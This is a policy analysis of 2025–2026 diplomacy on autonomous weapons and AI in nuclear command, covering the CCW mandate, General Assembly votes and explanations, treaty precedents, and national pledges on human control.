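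**The United States** wanted voluntary rules but was more flexible than Russia. Løvold describes only Russia as refusing the text of 2:00 on Saturday, so Washington may have been ready to accept it. That text no longer promised a treaty, so accepting it would have committed the United States to little. Still, American policy has hardened. The United States neither opposed nor abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, but it voted against the one in October 2026. Between those votes, President Trump's security strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes. During the conference, American officials said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control that week.

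**Israel** has moved the same way, from abstaining in 2024 to voting against in 2026. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye were among the states resisting binding rules in Geneva.

The positions of **the United Kingdom, France and Germany** are less clear, because press reports differ. The Guardian listed all three among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Politico put only Britain in that group, and reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and that Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The wording kept changing that week, so the two reports may describe different moments. In both reports, the three largest military powers in Western Europe did not join the seven sponsors in demanding a protocol, although two EU members, Belgium and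 Ireland, were among the sponsors.

**China**, Iran and **Ukraine**, which had all abstained in 2024, were open to a new protocol, according to the Guardian. China may give up little by supporting one. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly, for instance as weapons that nobody can stop once activated, that few real systems would qualify. Ukraine's position is more surprising, because its army depends on drones and is making them more autonomous. A protocol that did not cover weapons aimed at vehicles might suit Ukraine, particularly if Russia were bound by the same rules.

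**India** voted against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023 and abstained on the second in 2024. Indian diplomats have generally called a treaty premature and defended the CCW as the right forum. They take part actively in its expert group, where Automated Decision Research recorded at least five Indian statements in the March 2026 session.

Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told Newsweek that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument. The opponents include several of the leading makers and exporters of military drones.

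### A "significant achievement" or a diluted mandate

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", but also described it as a glass "half full or half empty" because Guterres had wanted more. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a significant step forward. Campaigners were much less pleased. Stop Killer Robots described a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Human Rights Watch called the results "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), and the ICRC expressed regret.

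Comparing the new mandate with the old one gives Nakamitsu's view some support. In 2023 the experts' task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to write the instrument itself. All 128 parties, including Russia, agreed to this. The new mandate also leaves out the 2023 verbs "consider and formulate", which someone had put back into the text on Thursday.

Campaigners complain that two more years may bring no obligations while armies buy more of the weapons. They are right that the mandate commits no state to a treaty. But a mandate to negotiate a protocol would also have left Russia with a veto, because the parties adopt protocols by consensus. Supporters lost a shared aim and a deadline for reaching it. With those, a government that blocked the final draft in 2028 would have had to explain why it was rejecting a treaty it had agreed to write.

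The outcome also creates an awkward choice for Stop Killer Robots. In October it had urged states to reject a mandate with no specified outcome, but its closest allies accepted such a mandate. If it boycotts the expert group, it will lose influence over the draft, but if it takes part, it will help legitimise a process it has called meaningless.

### Why the numbers of supporters differ

Campaigners and journalists use at least three totals for the states on the campaigners' side, and each measures something different.

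The 76 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, but not all of them said the result should be binding. Six of them are outside the CCW and have no say in its decisions. The other 70 are CCW parties, up from the 66 that Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted in an August briefing about a month earlier.

The count of 98 states dates from the middle of the November conference. The campaign said in the headline of its announcement that these states support a legally binding instrument, while JURIST reported that they support one or are open to negotiating one. JURIST's description is weaker, because a government may be open to talks and still dislike the resulting treaty. If all 98 are CCW parties, they make up 77 per cent of the membership.

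The 130 states have each expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since the campaign's monitoring began. This running total includes states outside the CCW and does not require support for any particular text, forum or timetable. It is therefore the largest of the three counts and the least informative about how a negotiation would go. It leaves out some of the 76 states because, according to Automated Decision Research, they have not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument.

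Group statements also affect the totals, because when the African Group speaks, the count can include governments that have said nothing individually. By the last morning of the September session, only 53 states had made national statements in its formal meetings. Among the 26 most active states in March, 13 supported a legal instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Support was thus weaker among the most active governments than in the CCW as a whole. Many of the silent governments have small missions in Geneva, so their silence does not mean their support is insincere. But a campaign that moved to another forum would need some of them to send negotiators and pay for meetings.

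### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee votes first and the full Assembly follows, usually about a month later. The figures are votes in favour, against and abstaining:

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
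| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Draft of October 2026 | 163–5–9 | |

Small changes in these totals mean little. Between the two votes in 2024, for example, support rose from 161 to 166 when Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada joined the states in favor, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) gives the final tally.

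The requests in the resolutions have changed more than the votes. The first resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons, as Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reported, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The second set up talks in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The more than sixty UN members that have not joined the CCW could therefore take part. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, treat the move from Geneva to New York as part of a wider spread of discussions on military AI across UN forums.

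The third resolution asked the CCW to finish the elements with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The October 2026 draft went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

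Campaigners can fairly say that support held steady while the request became more demanding. But the October text called for "an instrument", not necessarily a binding one, and left the work in the CCW. A government could therefore vote for it and oppose a protocol three weeks later without contradicting itself. This helps explain why the Geneva mandate was diluted despite the 163 votes in New York.

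The Assembly also deals with military AI more broadly, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks leave out. Resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain, passed the First Committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed it. On the same day, the committee approved a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command by a much smaller margin.

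Governments held informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 under resolution 80/58. Kenya announced there that it would host the next summit on responsible military AI, in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security. Campaigners can use the exchanges to raise software like Lavender and Maven, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover. But the exchanges have no mandate to negotiate rules, so diplomacy on this software, which has caused the most alarm in recent wars, is at an earlier stage than diplomacy on autonomous weapons.

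### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about the danger would have to pursue legal rules elsewhere. A week earlier Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process". Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* notes that regional groups in Latin America and Africa have already issued joint statements in favour of regulation. Such a process can start either with one government inviting the others, as Canada did on landmines, or with a General Assembly vote to open negotiations, as happened with the nuclear ban treaty.

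The landmine treaty followed a disappointing CCW protocol in May 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States attended and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. When the other states refused, it left. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

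The ban on cluster munitions followed a similar course ten years later. After CCW states failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, Norway invited interested governments to Oslo, where 46 of them promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In Dublin, 107 states adopted the text in May 2008. Britain gave up its cluster munitions during the final talks, which helped persuade other NATO members to support the treaty.

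Several conditions made these treaties possible. Canada and Norway were willing to pay for conferences and to offend an ally. The rules did not let states that opposed a treaty veto it. Doctors and deminers could count the victims and identify the weapon that had hurt them. Most important, many generals could do without the weapons. A 1996 ICRC study, which serving and retired officers endorsed, found that anti-personnel mines had rarely decided a battle. Britain, France and Germany, which had large stocks of both weapons, joined both treaties.

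Few armies would say the same of autonomous weapons today. Ukraine and Russia both want drones that jamming cannot stop, and other armies are watching closely. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. All of them except Finland also abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Governments that have just left the landmine treaty are unlikely to give up a newer weapon that their enemy is keeping.

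An exemption like the one in the cluster munition treaty might make a separate treaty more attractive to these states. The cluster munition treaty permits munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition exceeds a minimum weight, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy itself. One such munition is the German SMArt 155 shell, which searches for armoured vehicles. The negotiators in Dublin accepted a weapon that finds its own target because it leaves fewer unexploded munitions behind. The campaigners' two-tier proposal would allow a similar compromise for weapons that attack tanks.

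A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind the forces whose conduct worries campaigners most, but it could still have effects. Parties would have to keep their own armies and police within its limits and could refuse to make or export prohibited weapons. NATO members that joined would need to know what an American drone was doing before their troops helped to launch it. Banks might stop financing the weapons, and manufacturers might stop making them. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States has never joined the treaty banning them. The company had lost foreign customers, and some investors were avoiding it.

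Stigma also has limits. The United States, which is outside the landmine treaty, hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades, but it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, a year after sending cluster munitions. The treaties on both weapons made them rarer and politically harder to use or supply, but did not keep them from a government that badly wanted them. The pressure would probably be weaker for autonomous drones, because they are more useful and violations would be harder to spot.

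Which states join a treaty would matter more than how many do. A treaty among 100 states that make no drones would change little on the battlefield for years, though it might stop some of them from buying prohibited models. It would have much more effect if France, Germany, South Korea or Türkiye joined, because they make and sell weapons. None of the four pushed for a protocol in November.

The votes would not be certain in the General Assembly either. The 130 states that support a binding instrument would easily form a majority if they all voted to open negotiations, but some may not support negotiating outside the CCW, and many governments will probably say that they should wait for the expert group's report in 2028. The new mandate gives them a respectable reason to wait, which may be one of its main benefits for the treaty's opponents.

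States would not have to choose between the two forums, however. The CCW went on discussing cluster munitions after the Dublin treaty, and in 2011 the United States promoted a weaker protocol there that Russia, China and India might have accepted. The protocol failed because the CCW decides by consensus and about fifty states objected. Most of them were members of the stricter treaty who feared that the protocol would make the weapons acceptable again.

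## How states have answered on AI in nuclear command and control

The General Assembly first dealt with AI in nuclear command and control on 1 December 2025, when it adopted the non-binding resolution 80/23. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Six of them voted against it, including three that had already publicly promised much of what the Assembly asked for.

Mexico started consultations on the text in July 2025 and submitted a draft on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more sponsors joined later, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, according to the library entry for the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025). All sixteen sponsors have signed or joined the TPNW, but the resolution never mentions that treaty. The omission was prudent because France, the United Kingdom and the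 United States routinely object to resolutions that mention it.

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations voting record. Press accounts differ on the date and the draft's number. The Arms Control Association dates the vote to 6 November and calls the draft "A/80/56", which mixes the session number with the draft's own number, L.56. The full Assembly then adopted the draft by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

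### What the Assembly demands and what it urges

In the first of the four operative paragraphs of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. "Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly uses, though it creates no legal duty.

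The Assembly's demand covers nuclear command and control systems as a whole so, read literally, it applies to a program that filters satellite signals as well as to the launch order. The American and Chinese statement of November 2024, which the preamble notes, covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Assembly's broader wording partly addresses the campaigners' complaint that a promise about the final order leaves out most of the places where AI is being introduced.

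The wording is weak because it leaves "control" and "oversight" undefined. A government could claim to have oversight even if its officers never see the signals that warning software discards. The wording also omits the campaigners' term "meaningful" and any standard for how much a person must understand or how much time they must have. "Maintained" implies that the control already exists, so a government that believes it complies has no reason to change anything.

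In the gentler second paragraph, the Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" two points: that NC3 systems with AI in them will stay under human control and oversight, and that they "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The word "operationalizing" is important because it means the Assembly wants procedures as well as a declaration. But states need only report on those procedures "voluntarily", to unnamed "relevant forums", and "without prejudice to national security". The security exception could let them withhold nearly everything an outsider would want to know.

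Two other phrases are open to dispute. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon State" means only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967. If the Assembly used the term that way, the request does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. It is also unclear when software "initiates" a decision. A program that fires a missile plainly does, and arguably so does one whose alarm brings the president to an emergency conference. If the alarm counts, some existing warning software might already be in breach.

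In the third paragraph the Assembly "stresses the urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and leaves the work to existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. The fourth put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. That guaranteed states a place to present another text but did not oblige them to write one. When Mexico introduced the draft, it stressed that the plan was modest and would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to a transcript of the debate, United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

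Mennesson and Harjani (2026) are more enthusiastic about the resolution, which they describe in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* as having established "a key platform" for continuing dialogue, although an agenda item is a fairly limited platform. They argue more convincingly that the resolution gives later negotiators a phrase to start from in a field where nuclear-armed states disclose very little.

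In the preamble, the Assembly lists two kinds of concern about AI. The first, which campaigns also raise, is that AI could reduce human control, distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten the time they have. The second is technical limits, including malfunction, intrusion and "hallucinations", the term for confident but false output from an AI model. The paragraph on technical limits mistakenly describes "automation biases" as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. Automation bias is a failing of users, so the paragraph does not really cover the risk that an officer will trust a good system too much.

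### How the votes divided

The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia asked for votes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The committee voted separately on the preamble's paragraph about technical limits and on the paragraph that put the subject on the next agenda, then on the whole text. No one requested a separate vote on the demand for human control, so no government had to vote against that demand on its own.

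| Committee vote, 31 October 2025 | Technical limits | Next year's agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel | against | against | against |
| North Korea | abstained | abstained | against |
| China, India | abstained | abstained | abstained |
| Pakistan | for | abstained | abstained |
| Belgium, Canada, Japan | abstained | for | abstained |
| The other 27 NATO members without nuclear weapons | abstained | abstained | abstained |
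| South Korea | against | abstained | abstained |
| Australia | for | for | for |

The only other opponents in the committee were Argentina and Burundi. The Central African Republic joined them in the plenary.

All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained, even Norway, which hosted the 2013 Oslo conference. The four EU members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) all voted in favour. Of the countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, only Australia voted in favour. Belarus, which is under Russian protection, also abstained. Alliance membership therefore predicts these votes far better than views about AI could, though the votes of Belgium, Canada and Japan on the agenda paragraph suggest that a few allies wanted the discussion to continue.

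More than fifty parties to the TPNW voted for the resolution in committee, close to half of all votes in favour. No party voted against it. Two parties, Fiji and Mongolia, abstained, and several small ones, such as Palau and Samoa, did not vote. The Marshall Islands, which sued the nuclear-armed states but has not joined the TPNW, also abstained.

Mexico's achievement is clearer when compared with the Assembly's annual resolution supporting the TPNW, which passed on the same day in December by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI text had almost exactly as many supporters but 36 fewer opponents. Japan, for example, voted against the TPNW resolution in committee but abstained on AI. The sponsors left the ban treaty out and asked for something mild, which persuaded many governments not to oppose the text but did not increase the number that supported it. The reduced opposition may still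 be useful if the goal is a norm that nuclear-armed states will one day accept.

### The reasons states gave

France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. The three governments repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

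The factual part of their objection is fair. The preamble mentions opportunities only for disarmament, which AI might help to verify and make irreversible, and for which it might help hold governments to account. It doesn't mention the benefits that interest a nuclear commander, such as better warning or networks that survive an attack. Mexico probably left these out on purpose. In the same weeks, it was arguing that governments should "avoid a narrative of the benefits" of military AI, according to Acheson (2025), in *Tech Won't Save Us*.

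It is harder to see why this complaint should lead to a vote against the text. Australia also said the text needed more balance, but voted yes because it wanted to send "an important demand signal" about human control. Japan and India raised the benefits too and abstained. The three Western governments voted against a text that took note of their pledges in its preamble, commended them and asked others to follow.

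Mennesson and Harjani suggest a more convincing motive, which is that the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. The request to publish policies and procedures is the obvious candidate for creating such expectations. American hostility to UN work on AI probably mattered as well. When the United States opposed the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI that autumn, it warned of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. But hostility to UN work on AI cannot explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed or abstained on the broader resolution when it reached the plenary. They apparently disliked the application to nuclear weapons.

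Russia made the fullest case against the resolution. Its delegate said that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider question of strategic stability, the balance that keeps either side from gaining by a first strike. He argued that states with nuclear weapons should discuss such sensitive matters mainly among themselves. He also said the resolution was premature because governments share no definition of AI or human control, and commitments made without one would be open to "varied interpretations". He asked other delegations to join Russia in voting against it.

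Russia is right about the definitions, but the third paragraph calls for the common understandings that Russia said were missing, and the United States and China made a pledge without them. The argument that the nuclear-armed states should talk first is more serious, because only they know how their systems work and can change them. But everyone else would suffer the consequences of a mistake. TPNW members had told the committee that month that nuclear weapons put every state's security at risk, including that of states that reject them.

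India's position lies between these. Its written explanation (India 2025) stated that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but added that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India also considered the concepts too unsettled. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan thought the text too narrow and wanted it to include dangers from AI outside NC3. Pakistan also complained that the sponsors had overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run these systems and what they disclose about them. Mennesson and Harjani report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-armed states.

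Some supporters thought Mexico had given away too much. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the text had lost "a considerable portion" of its ambition and that the nuclear-armed states still did not support it. Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in the title because they consider the risks real. Iran, which also voted yes, added that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament.

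Switzerland's explanation of its vote is the most useful for anyone who wants to write a better text. Switzerland voted for the resolution but found that it took too little account of what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, and that it did not set out concretely how the follow-up should work. Switzerland also wanted more on how AI might lower the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on the paragraph about technical limits because it saw malfunction and intrusion as dangers of digital systems generally, not of AI specifically, and because the wording might suggest that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

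The second criticism is a good one. In the systems that officials describe, an AI error would have to get past analysts, a commander and a president before a missile was launched. Campaigners argue that all of them may be relying on the same faulty information. The resolution would be stronger if it described how an error could get past all of them, instead of moving straight from flawed output to "catastrophic outcomes".

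Most of the states that withheld support did not explain their votes. Reaching Critical Will lists twelve explanations of vote on the resolution, counting the joint one as a single statement. None came from Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi or the 29 NATO members that abstained. Loyalty to the United States, the United Kingdom and France is the obvious explanation for the NATO votes, but some of these governments may just as well have shared Switzerland's doubts and weighed them differently.

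### What NGOs can take credit for

NGOs promoted the resolution. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom called on every state to support it six days before the committee voted. Acheson (2025), in *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"*, called the draft an important step but criticised it for suggesting that AI might be useful for disarmament while ignoring the harm the technology does elsewhere, and for wording that did not necessarily rule out putting AI into NC3. After the vote, Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, wrote that the votes of the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signalled "grave danger".

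It is much harder to show that NGOs shaped the wording. When Mexico presented the draft, it thanked the delegations that had taken part in the consultations and credited individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, with raising the concern. It did not mention campaigners, but that proves little, since a diplomat seeking votes from sceptical governments has good reason to present a text as the work of states. The Nobel laureates meeting in Chicago also called for human control over nuclear command in July 2025, the month Mexico began consulting, but the timing is not evidence that they influenced the draft.

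The resolution's text gives mixed evidence of campaigners' influence. It states four times that its measures apply pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and it adds that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. Campaigners share that concern, but so do Mexico and Egypt, and diplomats were using such formulas long before anyone worried about AI. The resolution omits the campaigners' more distinctive demands: "meaningful" control, a firewall between AI and nuclear command, and an end to launch on warning. If NGOs supplied language for the first draft, governments may have removed it between July and October, which would fit Egypt's complaint about lost ambition. The early drafts and the comments on them could show whether this happened.

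Campaigners more likely influenced the resolution indirectly. Austria and Mexico hosted conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan and Kiribati have lived with the effects of nuclear tests. They and the other sponsors belong to a group of governments that has worked with ICAN and other campaigners for over a decade and produced the TPNW. When AI became a concern, the group already existed and knew how to get a text through the First Committee. Campaigners can reasonably claim to have helped build that group, even if they wrote none of the resolution.

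### The NPT conference and the parties to the ban treaty

The resolution referred the subject to "meetings of parties to relevant treaties", the most important of which was the NPT Review Conference that opened in April 2026. The Holy See and IPPNW both raised AI with the conference. Because the conference decides by consensus, any of the governments that had voted against the resolution could block an agreement there.

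Their explanations from the previous autumn indicate what each might have accepted. The three Western governments had their own wording on human control, and a passage that repeated it and praised the benefits of AI would have met their stated objection. China had agreed to narrower wording with the United States. Russia's objection was the hardest to satisfy by redrafting, because Russia rejected any commitment made before governments had agreed on definitions, and doubted that a conference of mostly non-nuclear states was the place to discuss the matter. But Russia was not the only obstacle to international commitments on AI in NC3, since three of the other four had just voted against a text that asked for little more than they said they were doing.

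The conference ended without a final document, so the NPT's members have made no joint commitment on AI. Under the consensus rule, a dispute over one passage can block the whole document, including language on human control that nobody opposes. In 2022, Russia rejected the final document over references to the occupied nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, and everything else the delegates had negotiated was lost too. The General Assembly can pass a separate text on AI every year, but that text may not have the agreement of any government with nuclear weapons.

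AI was not every campaigner's priority at the NPT conference either, and the joint statement by experts and campaigners left it out. That was defensible, since a government can promise to keep humans in control and still continue adding missiles.

The parties to the TPNW could agree on AI much more easily. Their first review conference was due in late 2026 under a South African president, and almost all the parties that voted on resolution 80/23 had supported it. A declaration repeating the resolution would add little, because the same governments would be making it. They could do more by answering the questions that Mexico's text left open, above all what a person must know and be able to do to count as being in control. They could also state that the treaty's ban on assisting with nuclear weapons covers software for another country's nuclear command. That would bind the parties themselves,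 whether or not the nuclear-armed states agreed.

Working through the TPNW carries a tactical risk. The 29 NATO members abstained on a resolution that did not mention the treaty, and many of them vote against resolutions that do. If human control over NC3 came to be seen as a TPNW project, some of them could move from abstaining to voting against. The governments most easily alienated might be Belgium, Canada and Japan, which voted to keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda and would be the most useful to win over.

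## State pledges, national law and company limits

The UN talks have produced no binding rules on AI in weapons or in nuclear command, so the existing limits come from governments' own promises, national law, and companies that restrict how customers use their software. NGOs have used all of these as stopgaps and as material for a future treaty. Most of the public record is from the United States, where each kind of limit has been easier to weaken than to extend.

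### Four promises about human control

The most detailed promise dates from August 2022, when the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a joint paper to that year's NPT review conference. As the Arms Control Association records, they undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Kimball quotes three later statements:

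- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".
- Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.
- The United States told the same conference that it would keep a human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

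The US Department of State's *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* called the 2022 promise a "clear red line". It is clear for the most extreme case, since all four statements forbid a program to launch missiles without any human approval. They differ on two less extreme cases. In the first, software discards most of the sensor signals and summarises the rest, and a president decides from the summary. In the second, a leader approves a retaliatory strike in advance, and sensors trigger it later if they detect that an attack has destroyed the capital.

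| Promise | Software filters the warning and a president decides | A leader approves a launch in advance and sensors trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Forbidden if the filtering counts as "critical" and nobody controls it | Forbidden, since carrying out the decision requires human control |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Permitted | Arguably permitted, since a human took the decision |
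| Russia, 2026 | Permitted if human judgement remains "decisive" | Arguably permitted on the same condition |
| US, 2026 | Permitted if someone is "in the loop" | Forbidden, since someone must be in the loop at the launch |

The first case depends on the word "informing". Biden and Xi left it out, so under their statement AI could assemble everything a president sees. The 2022 paper includes it, but only for "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions are critical. A government could classify removing false missile tracks as routine data cleaning.

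The 2026 American wording broadens the promise by dropping "critical". But it probably also weakens it by replacing "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", because an officer who watches a display is in the loop without controlling what appears there. The Biden administration had already used "in the loop" in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the promise has survived a change of president, even though American policy on autonomous weapons hardened in the same period.

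The second case has a close precedent in Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation after a strike on Moscow. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a bunker. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. With those officers in place, Russia can reasonably say that human judgement is decisive. If software replaced them, Russia could still argue that a leader had made the decision by switching the system on.

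None of the four statements commits a government to change anything. The three Western governments introduced their promise with the words "consistent with long-standing policy", and Russia called its approach an "immutable constant". The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the meeting between Biden and Xi, who did not sign a joint text. China has otherwise said little. India's promise, made when it explained its UN vote in 2025, covers only the decision. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly publish a policy on how it controls them.

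Campaigners treat the pledges as a minimum. The Arms Control Association calls them "meaningful first steps". Kimball describes the consensus behind them as the best there is, but complains that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each puts the principle into practice. Su and Chernavskikh observe that governance in this field has stayed focused on keeping a human in the loop while AI has advanced quickly.

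### The political declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 the United States tried to get other governments to adopt its promise. At a conference in The Hague, the State Department announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that any government could endorse. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the declaration's sentence on nuclear weapons a "cardinal proposal". The sentence repeated the 2022 wording almost exactly, with "States should" in place of "we will".

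The version that the United States opened for endorsement in November 2023 did not contain the sentence, most likely because nearly all the governments it hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons. To some of them, a sentence about "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use could have seemed to approve such decisions, and it asked nothing of their own armed forces. Removing it probably made endorsements easier to collect, and the declaration had more than fifty by the end of 2024. But Russia and China, whose promises would have mattered most to the United States, did not endorse it. Kimball adds that diplomatic work on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration.

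The Hague conference was also the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. The summits bring together governments, companies, researchers and NGOs, and each has ended with a non-binding text. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported the 2023 "call to action", which did not mention nuclear weapons.

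In September 2024, the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action" restored the sentence on nuclear weapons. It declared it essential to keep human control and involvement for all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Nearly a hundred countries took part, and about sixty endorsed the text, including the United States but not China. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on the narrower wording, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may therefore have objected to a promise that also covered the information behind a decision, or it may have preferred to deal with Washington alone.

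Support had fallen by the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 governments present signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Kimball thinks the summits have done important work but cover too much, from AI safety to innovation to autonomous weapons, to deal properly with nuclear command.

The summits give NGOs a place in the room with officials, which the CCW did not do in November 2026. They also let governments without nuclear weapons endorse a standard for those that have them. But the Seoul text is now much weaker evidence of agreement, because the United States, which wrote the original sentence, has since stopped signing the summits' declarations.

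### Promising control and refusing to be checked

Most nuclear-armed states say that humans will stay in control, yet none of them voted for General Assembly resolution 80/23, which asked for much the same thing. This is partly because a government can change its own pledge without anyone's consent but cannot do the same with a resolution. The United States, for example, could reword the 2022 text in 2026 and drop it from the political declaration.

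Governments also have a reasonable military reason to refuse the resolution's request to publish their procedures. If a government revealed which signals its warning software discards, an attacker could try to make a real launch look like one of them. Secrecy protects against this, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how carefully a system was designed.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* includes the difficulty of verifying limits on AI among its five guiding principles and recommends that governments manage the risk through self-imposed limits. A government may find it hard to be sure even of its own software. Mennesson and Harjani point out that there is little real data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, and that an enemy could corrupt the training data without anyone noticing until a crisis. An official could therefore certify an unsafe system in good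 faith.

Outsiders could more easily check what people do than what the code does. A government could invite foreign officers to an exercise in which the software gives a false warning, to see whether the staff catch it. It could also publish the rule that data from two independent sensors must reach the assessing officers by separate routes, without revealing what the sensors can detect. These measures would help with governments that intend to keep their promises but have not worked out how, which the undefined terms in all four promises suggest is a real possibility. They would not expose a government determined to cheat, since it could stage the exercise and run a different system the next day.

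A country's own legislators and auditors are best placed to check whether it keeps its promises, because those with security clearances can read classified contracts, interview officers and watch exercises that are closed to foreign inspectors. But they need a rule to check against, and a diplomatic statement is a poor substitute for one.

### From a spending ban to a statement of policy

Kimball calls "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate and asks for national legislation. The main American attempt began in April 2023, when Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Ken Buck, a Republican, also sponsored it in the House.

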